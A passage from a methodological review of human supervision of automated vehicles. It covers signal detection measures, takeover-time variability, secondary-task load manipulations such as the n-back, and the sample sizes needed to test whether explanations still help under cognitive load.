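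Ratings can also understate a display's benefits. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explanations took over sooner but rated the car less useful and less acceptable. A designer who relied on the questionnaires would have dropped that display, even though it gave people more time, and kept Colley and colleagues' displays, which taught people little. Eye movements show more directly what people attend to.

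### Better judgement or more reluctance

To distinguish good judgement from readiness to act, researchers need to count both missed failures and needless interventions. Either count alone can mislead, because a supervisor can avoid missing failures by braking at every possible hazard, or avoid needless interventions by never touching the controls. Signal detection theory provides a way to combine the two counts.

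The theory treats each event as producing some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Failures usually produce more evidence than harmless events, but the two overlap, since a shadow can look like an obstacle and a grey trailer can look like sky. The supervisor intervenes when the evidence passes a threshold. Intervening in time during a failure is a hit, and intervening during a harmless event is a false alarm. Two numbers then describe the supervisor:

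d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the supervisor tells failures from harmless events. It is zero for someone who intervenes equally often in both. The criterion, c, is the supervisor's threshold for intervening. It is zero when their miss rate equals their false-alarm rate, and it rises as they become more reluctant to intervene.

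In an invented example, a supervisor catches 80 percent of failures and intervenes in 10 percent of harmless events. After the carmaker adds explanations, the figures fall to 70 percent and 5 percent.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| False alarms | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| d′ | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 0.52 + 1.64 = 2.17 (after rounding) |
| c | −0.5 × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22 | −0.5 × (0.52 − 1.64) = 0.56 |

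Sensitivity (d′) has barely changed, while the criterion has more than doubled, so the supervisor is more reluctant to intervene and no better at telling failures from correct driving. An explanation that leads to over-trust could easily have this effect. To raise d′, an explanation has to look different when the car is wrong, as an arrow pointing into the wrong lane does.

Counting only needless interventions would show that explanations had halved them, while counting only missed failures would show a rise from 20 to 30 percent. Combining the two into a percentage of correct decisions doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how common failures are. If half of the events in an experiment are failures, the supervisor's accuracy falls from 85 to 82.5 percent. If 1 event in 100 is a failure, it rises from 89.9 to about 94.8 percent. In 1,000 such events, the explanations would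 prevent about 50 needless interventions but lead to one more missed failure. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. Needless light braking may be a nuisance, but needless emergency stops on a motorway would be dangerous.

To separate sensitivity from reluctance to intervene, an experiment needs harmless events in which people are free to intervene. If every event requires a takeover, researchers can measure the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate. Continuous driving is harder to score because it isn't divided into events. Researchers have to decide in advance which stretches of road count as harmless events, and counting more of them lowers the false-alarm rate even if people's behaviour doesn't change.

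In Taylor and colleagues' study, drivers were free to refuse the robot's requests. On the first drive, when the robot volunteered its reasons, drivers complied about equally often whether its information was accurate or inaccurate. On the second drive, those with the inaccurate robot complied less. The researchers concluded that the unprompted reasons had kept people trusting the inaccurate robot when they shouldn't have.

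Because the order of the drives was fixed, another explanation is that people had had longer to notice the mistakes by the second drive. Drivers also refused only 9 of 240 requests, and it isn't clear that refusing was good judgement. The requests came with real events such as fog and roadworks, even when some of the details were wrong, so complying was normally the right response. Each drive included events without a request, but the researchers did not report how often people intervened in them. Lower compliance could therefore mean worse judgement or more reluctance. The car also avoided any obstacle by itself when a driver refused, so refusing had no bad consequences.

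### The slow tail

Two supervisors can have the same average response time but very different chances of crashing. Suppose both average 2.5 seconds and have to respond within 4 seconds. The standard deviation, which measures how far responses typically fall from the average, is 0.4 seconds for one supervisor and 1.0 second for the other. If their times follow a normal distribution, the more consistent supervisor misses the deadline about once in 11,000 events, and the other misses it about once in 15.

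Comparing average takeover times would not distinguish a consistent supervisor from an erratic one with the same average. It would also miss the benefit of an explanation that made the erratic supervisor more consistent. If the average stayed at 2.5 seconds but the standard deviation fell from 1.0 to 0.7 seconds, missed deadlines would fall from 7 percent to under 2 percent. The unchanged takeover times in the 64-person study therefore don't show whether explanations helped with the slowest responses, which matter most for safety.

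Slower tasks usually have more spread, so researchers often divide the standard deviation by the average to get the coefficient of variation. It is 0.16 for the consistent supervisor and 0.40 for the erratic one. Real takeovers look more like the erratic case. Among the studies in Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers who were reading when the takeover request came took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds and a coefficient of variation of 0.50.

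However, that figure describes the spread across a group of drivers. Some drivers might always be fast and others always slow, or each driver might be fast one day and slow the next. A carmaker could give consistently slow drivers earlier warnings, but if each driver varies from day to day, it would have to plan for anyone having a bad day. Telling these two possibilities apart requires measuring the same person over repeated, comparable events.

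The normal distribution also underestimates how often the consistent supervisor misses the deadline. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. If the two supervisors' times instead follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape, with the same averages and standard deviations, the erratic supervisor misses the deadline 8 percent of the time instead of 7. The consistent supervisor's rate rises more than tenfold, from 0.01 percent to 0.12 percent. Estimates of rare failures depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, where there are the fewest data to check that assumption.

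Average takeover time also leaves out people who never respond, because they have no time to record. Taylor and colleagues' average left out the nine refusals for this reason. If an explanation distracts the slowest people so much that they don't respond at all, the average improves. Reporting the share of people who responded before the deadline, with non-responses counted as misses, avoids this problem.

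### How many events each person needs

Measuring one person's consistency takes far more events than most experiments provide. With 10 responses, a measured standard deviation of 1.0 second could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 seconds, assuming a normal distribution. With 50 responses, the range narrows to about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds. Fifty comparable events per person in each condition is therefore a sensible minimum for a rough estimate.

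Estimating reliability by counting missed deadlines takes many observations. A supervisor who misses 7 of 100 deadlines could have a true miss rate between about 3 and 14 percent. To be 95 percent confident that someone misses fewer than 0.01 percent, researchers would need to see about 30,000 events without a miss, so they have to rely on assumptions about the tail of the response-time distribution.

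Signal detection analysis needs many failures and many harmless events. For the supervisor in the worked example, 50 of each would put d′ between about 1.5 and 2.7. Reliably detecting that one person's criterion shift from 0.22 to 0.56 would take about 190 failures and 190 harmless events in each condition, or 760 events in total. With few events, a supervisor is also more likely to get a perfect score, for which z is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a hit and half a miss to the count, but then catching every failure gives a z of 1.38 if there were 5 failures and 1.98 if there were 20.

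Taylor and colleagues recorded eight takeover requests per person. Liang, Kästle and colleagues used nine takeovers per person, each with a different combination of traffic and secondary task, and Huang and colleagues used two with an alert. Such numbers can be enough to compare group averages, because the events are pooled across many people, but they are too few to measure how consistent any one supervisor is. Adding more failures creates another problem, because someone who has faced fifty in an afternoon expects the next one.

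## How cognitive load and stress are imposed and checked

The third premise requires that supervisors in the loaded condition were under more load. Drivers in two recent simulator studies did a memory task called the 2-back. Their ratings of mental demand doubled in one study and fell in the other. Researchers therefore have to check how a task affected load in their own experiment.

### The main secondary tasks

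In the n-back task, people see or hear a series of items. For each one, they either report whether it matches the item n places earlier (the matching version) or repeat that earlier item (the recall version). The 2-back requires them to hold the last two items in mind and update them every few seconds. The table gives the correct answers for a short series.

| Digit heard | 4 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
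| Matching version | – | – | Match | No match | No match |
| Recall version | – | – | "4" | "9" | "4" |

N-back tasks also differ in whether they take drivers' eyes off the road. *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance* (Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) used a recall version. Another paper from the same project, *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control*, reports that the drivers heard digits over the car's speakers and answered aloud, which left their eyes and hands free. In the n-back task in *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time, and Traffic Density* (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2020), drivers had to look away from the road at a tablet, which showed a grid of pictures for half a second at a time, and press "Hit" or "Reject".

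In the Surrogate Reference Task, a visual search task, a person looks for the one slightly larger circle among many on a touchscreen and taps the area containing it. Making the circles more alike makes the search harder. The Stroop task shows colour words in the wrong colour, such as the word "red" in blue letters. The person has to suppress the habit of reading the word and say "blue" instead. Typing a message requires finding the words, hitting the keys and checking the result.

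| Task | What it mainly occupies | Eyes off the road? | Hands busy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-back, heard and spoken | Working memory, hearing, speech | No | No |
| 2-back on a tablet | Working memory, vision | Yes | Yes |
| Visual search on a touchscreen | Visual attention | Yes | Yes |
| Stroop on a screen, spoken answers | Suppressing a habit, vision, speech | Yes | No |
| Typing | Language, vision, finger control | Yes | Yes |

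Du and colleagues report that Wandtner and colleagues compared two of these tasks. Visual search on a handheld device made takeovers worse and led to more collisions, while drivers doing a spoken n-back task performed about as well as drivers with no task. An experimenter who had used only the search task might have attributed the worse takeovers to cognitive load rather than to the drivers' eyes and hands being occupied.

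Some of the delay in taking over is physical, because a driver holding a tablet has to put it down however little thought the task requires. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers with no task had their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.9 to 2.6 seconds for those doing things such as reading the news or answering questionnaires.

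In another experiment that Du and colleagues review, Zeeb and colleagues varied physical and mental demands separately. Drivers read or proofread a text on a tablet that was either handheld or mounted. Holding the tablet slowed their reactions and worsened their driving. Proofreading, the harder mental task, had these effects only when drivers had to steer, not when they had to brake. Load may therefore impair some responses but not others.

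The kind of mental work could also matter. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures*, put 42 drivers through 21 takeovers each, with ten seconds' notice. Beforehand, the drivers either had no extra task or did one of six:

- a 0-back, 1-back or 2-back
- counting backwards from 3,000 in threes or in fives
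- working out which way a traveller was facing from a spoken description of a route

After each takeover, the drivers rated their load from 1 to 21. Takeover time increased with rated load, and the increase was 0.07 seconds per point steeper for counting than for the memory tasks (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12). This is a difference between slopes, so five extra points of load would widen the gap between the tasks by 0.35 seconds. In their discussion, the researchers instead treat 0.07 seconds as the whole difference between the tasks at a given load. Drivers who reported more load also drove slightly more slowly after taking over, by 0.21 metres per second per point, which may reflect caution.

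The experimenters assigned the tasks, but drivers rated their own load after taking over. A slow or awkward takeover may have led them to report a higher load, so part of the relationship could reflect the takeover's effect on the rating. Counting backwards is continuous, whereas the n-back has pauses between items. Counting may have delayed people more because it left them no gap in which to look up, not because arithmetic uses a special mental resource.

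### Measuring spare capacity

Experimenters can also use a secondary task to measure load, on the assumption that someone with little spare capacity will respond slowly to a simple signal or miss it. The usual version is the detection response task, for which the international standard is ISO 17488, *Road vehicles* (2016).

A signal comes on at random intervals of three to five seconds and lasts up to one second, and the person presses a button as soon as they notice it. A press between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the signal starts counts as a hit. Slower presses and fewer hits indicate higher load. The signal can be a small light on a headset, a light in front of the driver or a vibration on the skin. The vibration seems best for supervisors, because they need their eyes to watch the road.

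Two minutes of monitoring would include about 30 signals, so researchers can estimate a supervisor's spare capacity without staging a failure. The estimate is an average over those two minutes, so it doesn't show how much capacity the supervisor had at the moment the car failed.

The task works poorly alongside typing. ISO warns that if a secondary task requires a key press every second or so, people may respond slowly only because their fingers are busy. *Sensitivity of Detection Response Task (DRT) to the Driving Demand*, by Bruyas and Dumont, reports a simulator study in which response times rose with the difficulty of a listening task but did not distinguish between easier and harder versions of a visual-manual one. ISO also cautions against treating the results as a measure of crash risk. Its example is a driver who watches a pedestrian for several seconds, which takes little mental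 effort but is dangerous.

The detection response task itself adds some load, and it may keep a bored supervisor alert by giving them something to respond to every few seconds. Researchers could deal with this by including the task in every condition, or by running it on separate drives without staged failures.

### Distraction, time pressure and stress

Other conditions can worsen supervision and look like cognitive load in the results. A driver reading a billboard, for example, is visually distracted but under little load. Time pressure means having little time for the task. Stress is a person's response to a threat or a demand they may not be able to meet, and it usually raises arousal, the general level of alertness and bodily activation. Fatigue builds up with long effort or too little sleep, and boredom comes from having too little to do.

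These conditions often occur together. Wang and colleagues' sessions lasted about three hours, so drivers were probably more tired by the last takeovers. The researchers varied the order of the tasks between drivers so that fatigue would not count against any one task. One label can also cover different conditions. *How task demands influence driver behaviour in conditionally automated driving* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "task demands" for both a shorter time budget, which leaves less time to think, and more complex traffic, which gives the driver more to think about.

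Shortening the time budget is the easiest way to put drivers under pressure, but it is an awkward stressor because it also changes what they have to do.

Goodridge and colleagues combined two levels of load with two time budgets. Thirty-seven drivers each took two drives in a simulated hands-off Level 2 car, one while doing the spoken 2-back and one while only watching the road. Each drive had ten takeover requests. At four of them, a car 25 metres ahead started braking as the request came, and a driver who did nothing would hit it in either three or five seconds.

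With the shorter budget, drivers braked after 1.16 seconds on average instead of 1.28. They also slowed down harder, at 3.2 metres per second squared instead of 1.7, and their position in the lane varied more. These differences cannot be attributed to pressure alone, because the researchers created the shorter budget by having the car ahead brake at 5.55 metres per second squared instead of 2. A car that brakes that hard looks more urgent, and the driver behind has to brake harder however calm they are.

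The 2-back had no consistent effect on how soon drivers braked, how hard they slowed down or how much they drifted in the lane. By the model's estimates, with the three-second budget it probably changed braking time by no more than about 0.1 seconds in either direction, so a long delay is unlikely. Sideways acceleration under load was slightly lower with the short budget and slightly higher with the long one, but these differences have no obvious bearing on safety.

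This is better evidence of a small effect than a non-significant p-value would be, but it applies only to the responses the researchers kept. They excluded collisions, implausibly fast reactions and drivers who already had their hands on the wheel. Their braking analysis used 241 of a possible 296 responses. If load caused some of the collisions, excluding them hid that harm. Excluding drivers with their hands on the wheel may also have removed some of the most watchful ones.

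According to the cognitive control hypothesis, load harms only the parts of driving that require deliberate thought, such as deciding whether to change lanes. Goodridge and colleagues suggest that braking for a car ahead is so well practised that it needs little conscious control. The proofreading experiment fits the hypothesis well, because the harder mental task affected steering but not braking. Goodridge and colleagues also cite Sun and He, who found that load made Level 2 drivers start preparing for hazards later.

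The reassuring result may not apply to silent failures, because every critical event in the experiment came with a takeover request and a car braking in plain view. Without a request, the supervisor has to work out that something is wrong, and if the hypothesis is right, load disrupts that kind of thinking.

Psychologists can induce stress without changing the driving. In the Trier Social Stress Test, people prepare a speech, deliver it to a panel of unresponsive judges, and then do mental arithmetic aloud in front of them. A simpler method is to have people gain or lose money based on their performance, though this may make them try harder without making them stressed.

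McGuire and Bernkopf, in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, separated stress from motivation by randomly assigning people to a stress condition, using the Trier test, and to a motivation condition, using money. Participants then learned patterns with advice from two AI partners, one more reliable than the other. Both manipulations affected reliance on the more reliable partner, but motivation had the stronger effect. People who were both stressed and motivated took longest to reject advice. This wasn't a driving task and nobody faced a deadline of a few seconds, but it shows that money can affect reliance in ways other than intensifying stress.

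A stressor and a secondary task could slow a supervisor down in different ways. The 2-back competes for working memory while the person is doing it, but they can stop to deal with a hazard. They can't put aside stress from the Trier test in the same way, and it continues after the judges have gone. Stress may also make them more alert, or narrow their attention to whatever seems most threatening. A supervisor who misses a trailer because they were remembering digits might need different help from one who misses it because they were worrying. A study of stress is therefore weak evidence about load, and vice versa.

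Cognitive load and stress overlap somewhat. A hard 2-back task can be stressful, and the arithmetic in the Trier test imposes cognitive load while it lasts. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding that the effects of load can persist for up to five minutes after a takeover.

### Checking the load and watching for trade-offs

A manipulation check tests whether a procedure changed what it was supposed to change. The most common check for load is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with separate scales for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. In Goodridge and colleagues' experiment, average ratings of mental demand rose from 39 without the 2-back task to 79 with it. Because drivers found the task demanding, the lack of an effect on their braking is more informative.

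Scores on the secondary task are another check. A low score can mean that the task was hard or that the person gave up, and a high score may not mean that the person was doing the task properly. In *EEG-based workload estimation across affective contexts*, only a quarter of the letters in the n-back were targets, so someone who treated every letter as a non-target would be right 75 percent of the time. The same task level can also load people differently. *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving* found that making the n-back harder affected older and younger drivers' scores to different degrees.

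Du and colleagues used these scores to check their manipulation of cognitive load. Eighty students each completed eight takeovers in a simulated Level 3 car, each after about 90 seconds of a 1-back or 2-back task. The takeover request came four or seven seconds before the potential collision, and there were either no oncoming vehicles or 15 per kilometre. Accuracy was about 95 percent on the 1-back and 89 percent on the 2-back, and students took slightly longer to answer the 2-back. The 2-back was therefore harder, and most students seem to have kept doing it.

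Students rated their readiness to take over at 69 on a 100-point scale after the 2-back, compared with 77 after the 1-back. They also took longer to look at the road, 1.26 seconds instead of 1.01. But they started steering or braking at almost the same time, after 2.30 seconds instead of 2.24, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers say in their summary that high load made performance worse, but the delay in looking at the road was the only reliable effect on what drivers did.

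The extra time before looking up was about 0.4 seconds in heavy oncoming traffic, but only 0.1 seconds and not statistically reliable without traffic. Du and colleagues suggest that students with the easier task used their spare capacity to watch the road when it was busy. This is plausible, but they did not analyse where students looked before the request.

Lead time made far more difference. In events that required a lane change, the minimum time to collision averaged 1.3 seconds with four seconds' notice and 3.0 seconds with seven. Traffic reduced the average from about 2.3 to 2.0 seconds. These averages leave out drivers who hit the obstacle or ran off the road, so they understate how badly the worst takeovers went.

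The students also had a reason not to look up immediately. The memory task kept running after the takeover request, and the ten best scorers would each earn an extra $20, while there was no bonus for driving well. The instructions were to end the task and take over at once, but some of the delay may come from students choosing to finish one more answer rather than from a limit on their mental capacity.

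The opposite choice is just as much of a problem. A participant who expects a failure can ignore the digits, watch the road and supervise perfectly well. The experimenter may then conclude that load does no harm, when the participant was hardly under load at all. The only way to notice this is to report both scores. In an invented example, supervisors do a 2-back with and without explanations:

| | Failures caught | 2-back accuracy |
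|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70% | 90% |
| With explanations | 80% | 75% |

People with explanations caught more failures (first column), but they may have paid less attention to the digits (second column), perhaps because the display kept reminding them of the road. They might have caught just as many failures without explanations if they had neglected the digits as much. A gain in supervision with no loss on the 2-back would be much more convincing. Researchers should also measure how well people do the 2-back by itself, to see how much worse they do it while supervising.

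Experimenters should tell participants which task comes first, and the payoffs must match that priority. Suppose a participant gets a new digit every three seconds and earns one cent for each correct answer, or $2 for ten minutes of perfect answers. If one failure occurs in that time and missing it costs $1, someone who can manage only one task well earns more by ignoring the road. This reverses the priorities of real driving, where avoiding a crash matters more than any phone call. Wang and colleagues also paid a bonus of up to 30 yuan for the cognitive tasks, on top of 70 yuan an hour.

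Telling participants to put supervision first is more realistic, but then they may drop the secondary task whenever the road looks difficult. Requiring a minimum score on the 2-back would discourage this. Experimenters could also stage failures when the road looks easy and participants are still working on the 2-back.

### Whether "no task" means low load

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment in which the secondary tasks seemed to lower the load. Thirty-eight drivers in a simulator responded to spoken takeover requests when either a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped or a crashed car blocked the left lane. Before each request, they had no extra task, held a conversation or did a spoken 2-back task.

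The hazard affected drivers' response times much more than the task did. With no task, drivers took about 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to deal with the crashed car. The 2-back changed the time for the pedestrian by an estimated 0.05 seconds.

This is weak evidence that load is harmless, because the 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 2.4 seconds faster to 2.5 seconds slower. Timing also started at the driver's first action, so it left out the time the driver took to notice the hazard and begin responding, which is when load would be most likely to cause a delay. The simulator recorded the car's movements only once a second, which is too infrequent to measure a delay of a few tenths of a second. The longer time for the pedestrian doesn't necessarily mean worse driving, because stopping for someone in the road is a different manoeuvre from changing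 lanes around a wreck.

Several measures of load were unexpectedly lower when drivers had a secondary task. With the 2-back, their average rating of mental demand fell from 3.9 to 2.7, and they reported less effort and frustration. Their skin-conductance responses, brief rises in sweating that usually accompany arousal, fell from 4.9 per event to about 2.0 with the 2-back and 3.0 with conversation. *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior* also reports a negative correlation between secondary tasks and rated workload, so the pattern may not be due to chance.

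Azimi and colleagues propose that watching an automated car with nothing else to do is itself demanding, because a driver has to stay ready for a rare event while their mind tends to wander. A memory task may give the driver something to focus on. The researchers also suggest that drivers may have neglected the secondary tasks to watch the road. They did not report the 2-back scores, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

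More mundane explanations are also possible. The number of skin-conductance responses fell, but the rate per minute did not change reliably. If the stretches without a task lasted longer, they would have produced more responses even at the same level of arousal. Drivers also filled in the questionnaire after each takeover, so they may have been rating the encounter with the pedestrian rather than the minutes before it. Goodridge and colleagues' drivers gave one rating for a whole drive of about 35 minutes, most of it spent on the 2-back or on watching the road. This difference could explain why the 2-back raised the ratings in one experiment and lowered them in the other.

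Having no task doesn't reliably mean low load. Without a task, one driver may be relaxed and attentive, another may wait anxiously and a third may be bored. If a 2-back task relieves boredom but also uses up working memory, the two effects could cancel out and leave supervision unchanged on average. An experiment that compares only "no task" with "2-back" can't detect these opposing effects.

Adding a 0-back would help. People would respond to one fixed target, such as the letter X, so they would listen and answer as often as in the 2-back but have almost nothing to remember. The difference between the 0-back and the 2-back would therefore mostly reflect memory load. Comparing the 0-back with no task would show the effect of having something to do. Wang and colleagues included a 0-back but analysed it together with the 1-back and 2-back as a single memory task, so they published neither comparison.

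## Whether the benefit of explanations depends on load

The fourth premise holds only if explanations still help when load is very high. Few experiments have varied both explanations and load, and most of those provide little evidence about drivers who have to notice a silent failure.

### Why load could push the benefit either way

An explanation can save effort, for instance by telling a busy supervisor why the car is braking so they can stop looking for the reason. If this is the main effect, explanations help most under load.

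Understanding an explanation also takes effort, which a busy person may not be able to spare. In that case, explanations help least under load and may do harm.

The answer may depend on the form of the explanation. Some evidence comes from experiments on controlling uninhabited vehicles, such as drones, in which an automated adviser recommends a vehicle for each mission. Researchers call the amount it reveals about its reasoning its transparency. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, operators given more transparent advice made correct decisions faster and rated their workload lower. Some earlier experiments had found that transparency slowed decisions, and others that it did not reduce workload. The paper suggests that its results differed because it used icons and graphics, while other researchers had mostly used text, which adds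 to what people must take in. This is plausible but not established, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

A third possibility is that supervisors under load check less and go along with the car whether or not it is right. They would then make fewer needless interventions but miss more failures. Explanations could strengthen this tendency. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, note that transparency can make people more accurate but also more inclined to agree with advice. In signal detection terms, an explanation could raise the criterion for intervening under load without raising sensitivity, so researchers need to estimate its effect separately for failures and for harmless events.

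### The transparency paradox

In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) turn the second prediction into a mathematical theory meant to explain why the same explanation improves decisions in some settings and worsens them in others. They propose that explanations lead people to question their own judgement, which uses up working memory. When people have more information than they can handle, they feel less in control of the decision and eventually stop engaging with the AI system.

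The theory tracks a person's sense of control, which it calls autonomy. Autonomy fluctuates at random around a trend, and the trend depends on the amount of information, I, on a scale from 0 to 5:

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

Here μ is the rate at which autonomy grows or shrinks, and μ₀ is its growth rate without an explanation. Both β and γ are positive, so more information always lowers the rate, and each further addition lowers it by more. With the chosen values (μ₀ = 0.10, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.01), autonomy grows at I = 1 (μ = 0.04) and shrinks at I = 4 (μ = −0.26). The rate crosses zero at about I = 1.5. People disengage when their autonomy falls to a boundary, which is lower for those with more working memory. At I = 4, people with average working memory disengage after a mean of about 25 minutes.

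The theory's best policy is to give information while autonomy is high and little information has built up, and to withhold it once autonomy is low. Applied to supervision, this suggests a car should explain less to a driver who is already overloaded.

The data behind the theory come from other researchers. For example, Margondai and Mouloua cite work by Wanner and colleagues in which physicians' performance was 55 percent with mentally demanding explanations of how a whole model worked, and 81 to 87 percent with explanations of single cases. Such findings make the theory plausible, but they are not tests of its equations, and Margondai and Mouloua chose some of the parameter values to reproduce the pattern.

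The rest of the evidence comes from modelling. The paper describes its five predictions as validated by simulation, with 5,000 simulated paths per condition. But the simulated people follow the theory's equations, so the results show that the mathematics is consistent, not that the predictions hold for real people. Experiments with people are under way.

The claim that a moderate amount of explanation is best is also an assumption. The theory defines the quality of a decision as a constant times I × exp(−0.04 × I²), which rises and then falls regardless of how real people behave. The formula peaks at I = 1/√(2 × 0.04), or about 3.5, but the peak in the paper's results is at 2.0.

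Applying the theory to supervising a car raises two further problems. The equations have no term for load from another task, so the advice to explain less to busy people is an interpretation that assumes a phone call lowers autonomy as information does. The model also assumes that information always lowers autonomy, which rules out explanations that save effort. The theory therefore can't be used as evidence against the first prediction, although it states the second precisely.

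### Two questions in one table

The standard way to choose between these predictions is a two-by-two design. Supervisors work with or without explanations, under low or high load, which makes four conditions. The analyst then fits this model:

performance = b0 + b1 × explanation + b2 × load + b3 × (explanation × load)

"Explanation" is 1 if the supervisor has explanations and 0 if not, and "load" is 1 for high load and 0 for low. The last term is therefore zero except for people who have both. In an invented example, performance is the percentage of failures that supervisors catch:

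| | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| High load | 60 | 75 | 15 |

Supervisors catch 80 percent at low load without explanations (b0). Explanations add 10 points at low load (b1), and high load subtracts 20 points without explanations (b2). If the two effects simply added up, supervisors under high load with explanations would catch 80 + 10 − 20 = 70 percent. They catch 75 percent, so b3 is 5 points.

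The coefficient b3 is the interaction effect. It is a difference of differences, the gain under high load minus the gain under low load:

b3 = (75 − 60) − (90 − 80) = 5

Explanations *help under load* if b1 + b3, which is 15 points here, is above zero. They *help more under load* than without it if b3 is above zero. The fourth premise requires only that explanations help under load. If supervisors under load had caught 66 percent of failures with explanations, b3 would be −4, but explanations would still have prevented 6 missed failures in every 100 and been worth having.

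A positive b3 can also be misleading, because it can occur when explanations help nobody. Suppose explanations distract relaxed supervisors, who drop from 80 to 70 percent, and make no difference to busy ones. Then b3 is +10, and a researcher could truthfully report that explanations had a more favourable effect under load.

The size of b3 still matters to a designer deciding whether the car should show more or less information when the driver is busy. b3 also helps distinguish between the theories, because it should be positive if explanations save the driver effort and negative if they add to it.

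Most of the driving experiments described earlier used only one level of load. Wiehr's drivers all had a number puzzle to play, so comparing them with and without an explanation estimates b1 + b3 for that task. Avetisyan's viewers had no other task, so the same comparison estimates b1. Subtracting one estimate from the other would not isolate b3, because the studies also differed in their explanations, participants and nearly everything else.

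How to interpret the coefficients depends on how the analyst coded the conditions. If the codes are 0 and 1, b1 is the gain at low load. If they are −0.5 and 0.5, b1 is the average gain, which is 12.5 points in the example. The gain under load is then b1 + 0.5 × b3, which is again 15 points.

A more serious mistake is to test the effect of explanations separately at each level of load and compare the p-values. If explanations help significantly under high load (p = 0.04) but not under low load (p = 0.08), the two gains may still be almost identical, and only a test of b3 shows whether they differ.

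### When easy events create an interaction

The 100 percent ceiling on detection rates can produce an interaction by itself. Suppose the staged failures are so obvious that supervisors under low load catch 98 percent of them without explanations. Explanations can then add at most 2 points, however good they are. If supervisors under high load improve from 80 to 90 percent, b3 will be at least 8, and explanations will seem to help mainly under load, but the experiment left almost no room for improvement under low load.

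One check is to convert the percentages with the z function from signal detection theory, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. On that scale, going from 80 to 90 percent is a gain of 0.44, and so is going from 98 to 99.4 percent. An explanation that improved both groups' detection equally on the z scale would therefore raise one group's percentage by 10 points and the other's by 1.4, which would look like an interaction of nearly 9 points.

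The interaction in the table has the same weakness. On the z scale, the gain is 0.44 at low load and 0.42 at high load, so the 5-point difference disappears. The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points suit someone counting crashes, because preventing 15 missed failures per 100 is better than preventing 10. But an interaction that vanishes when the scale changes is not reliable evidence that load changes how explanations work in the mind.

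Researchers can avoid much of the problem by running a pilot study and choosing failures that supervisors without added load catch perhaps 70 or 80 percent of the time. The objection also doesn't apply if explanations help at one level of load and do harm at the other, because stretching the scale can't turn a gain into a loss.

### Why interactions need so many people

An experiment can be large enough to show that explanations help and still be far too small to show whether the benefit depends on load. Suppose N people are divided equally among the four conditions, each person gives one score, and the scores in each condition have standard deviation σ. The average effect of explanations compares one half of the people with the other half. The interaction combines four means, each from only a quarter of the people. Their standard errors, which measure how far the estimates typically vary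 by chance, are:

average effect: 2σ / √N

interaction: 4σ / √N

The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice that of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, the ratio of its size to its standard error is only a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so raising that ratio to match the average effect's takes 4 × 4 = 16 times as many people.

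A study needs about 126 people to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the average benefit is half a standard deviation. If the benefit is 0.625 standard deviations at low load and 0.375 at high load, the average is still 0.5, but the study needs about 2,000 people to have the same chance of detecting the difference of 0.25.

The interaction is easier to detect if load removes the benefit completely. A gain of 1 standard deviation at low load and none at high load also averages 0.5, but the interaction is twice the average effect, so 126 people are enough to detect it. Small studies can therefore detect a complete loss of the benefit but will usually miss a partial one. To test only the fourth premise, researchers could skip the low-load condition and put all 126 people under load. They would learn whether explanations help under load, but not whether they help more than in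 an easy drive.

Repeated measures, in which each person goes through all four conditions, greatly reduce the number of people needed. Someone who is generally slow is slow in every condition, so that slowness cancels out when the analyst takes differences within each person. If people's scores in the different conditions correlate at 0.5, the required sample falls from 2,000 people to about 250. At a correlation of 0.8, about 100 are enough. The standard error of the interaction is still typically twice that of the average effect, but both are much smaller.

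Giving each person more events per condition also helps, because it averages out moment-to-moment variation. It doesn't remove real differences between people in how much explanations help them, which analysts represent with random effects. A drawback of putting each person through every condition is that a supervisor who has learned from the explanations what the car gets wrong will remember it in a later condition without them.

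*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, another study of uninhabited-vehicle control, needed 73 students to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a transparency effect of 0.43 standard deviations, according to its power analysis. Each student assigned vehicles to 150 missions. If the researchers had split the missions between low and high load, they would have needed roughly 1,170 students for the same chance of detecting an interaction half that size. A non-significant interaction in a simulator study of 40 drivers is therefore weak evidence that load doesn't change the benefit of explanations. The confidence interval for b3 is more useful, because it shows which differences the data rule out.

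### The closest tests in driving

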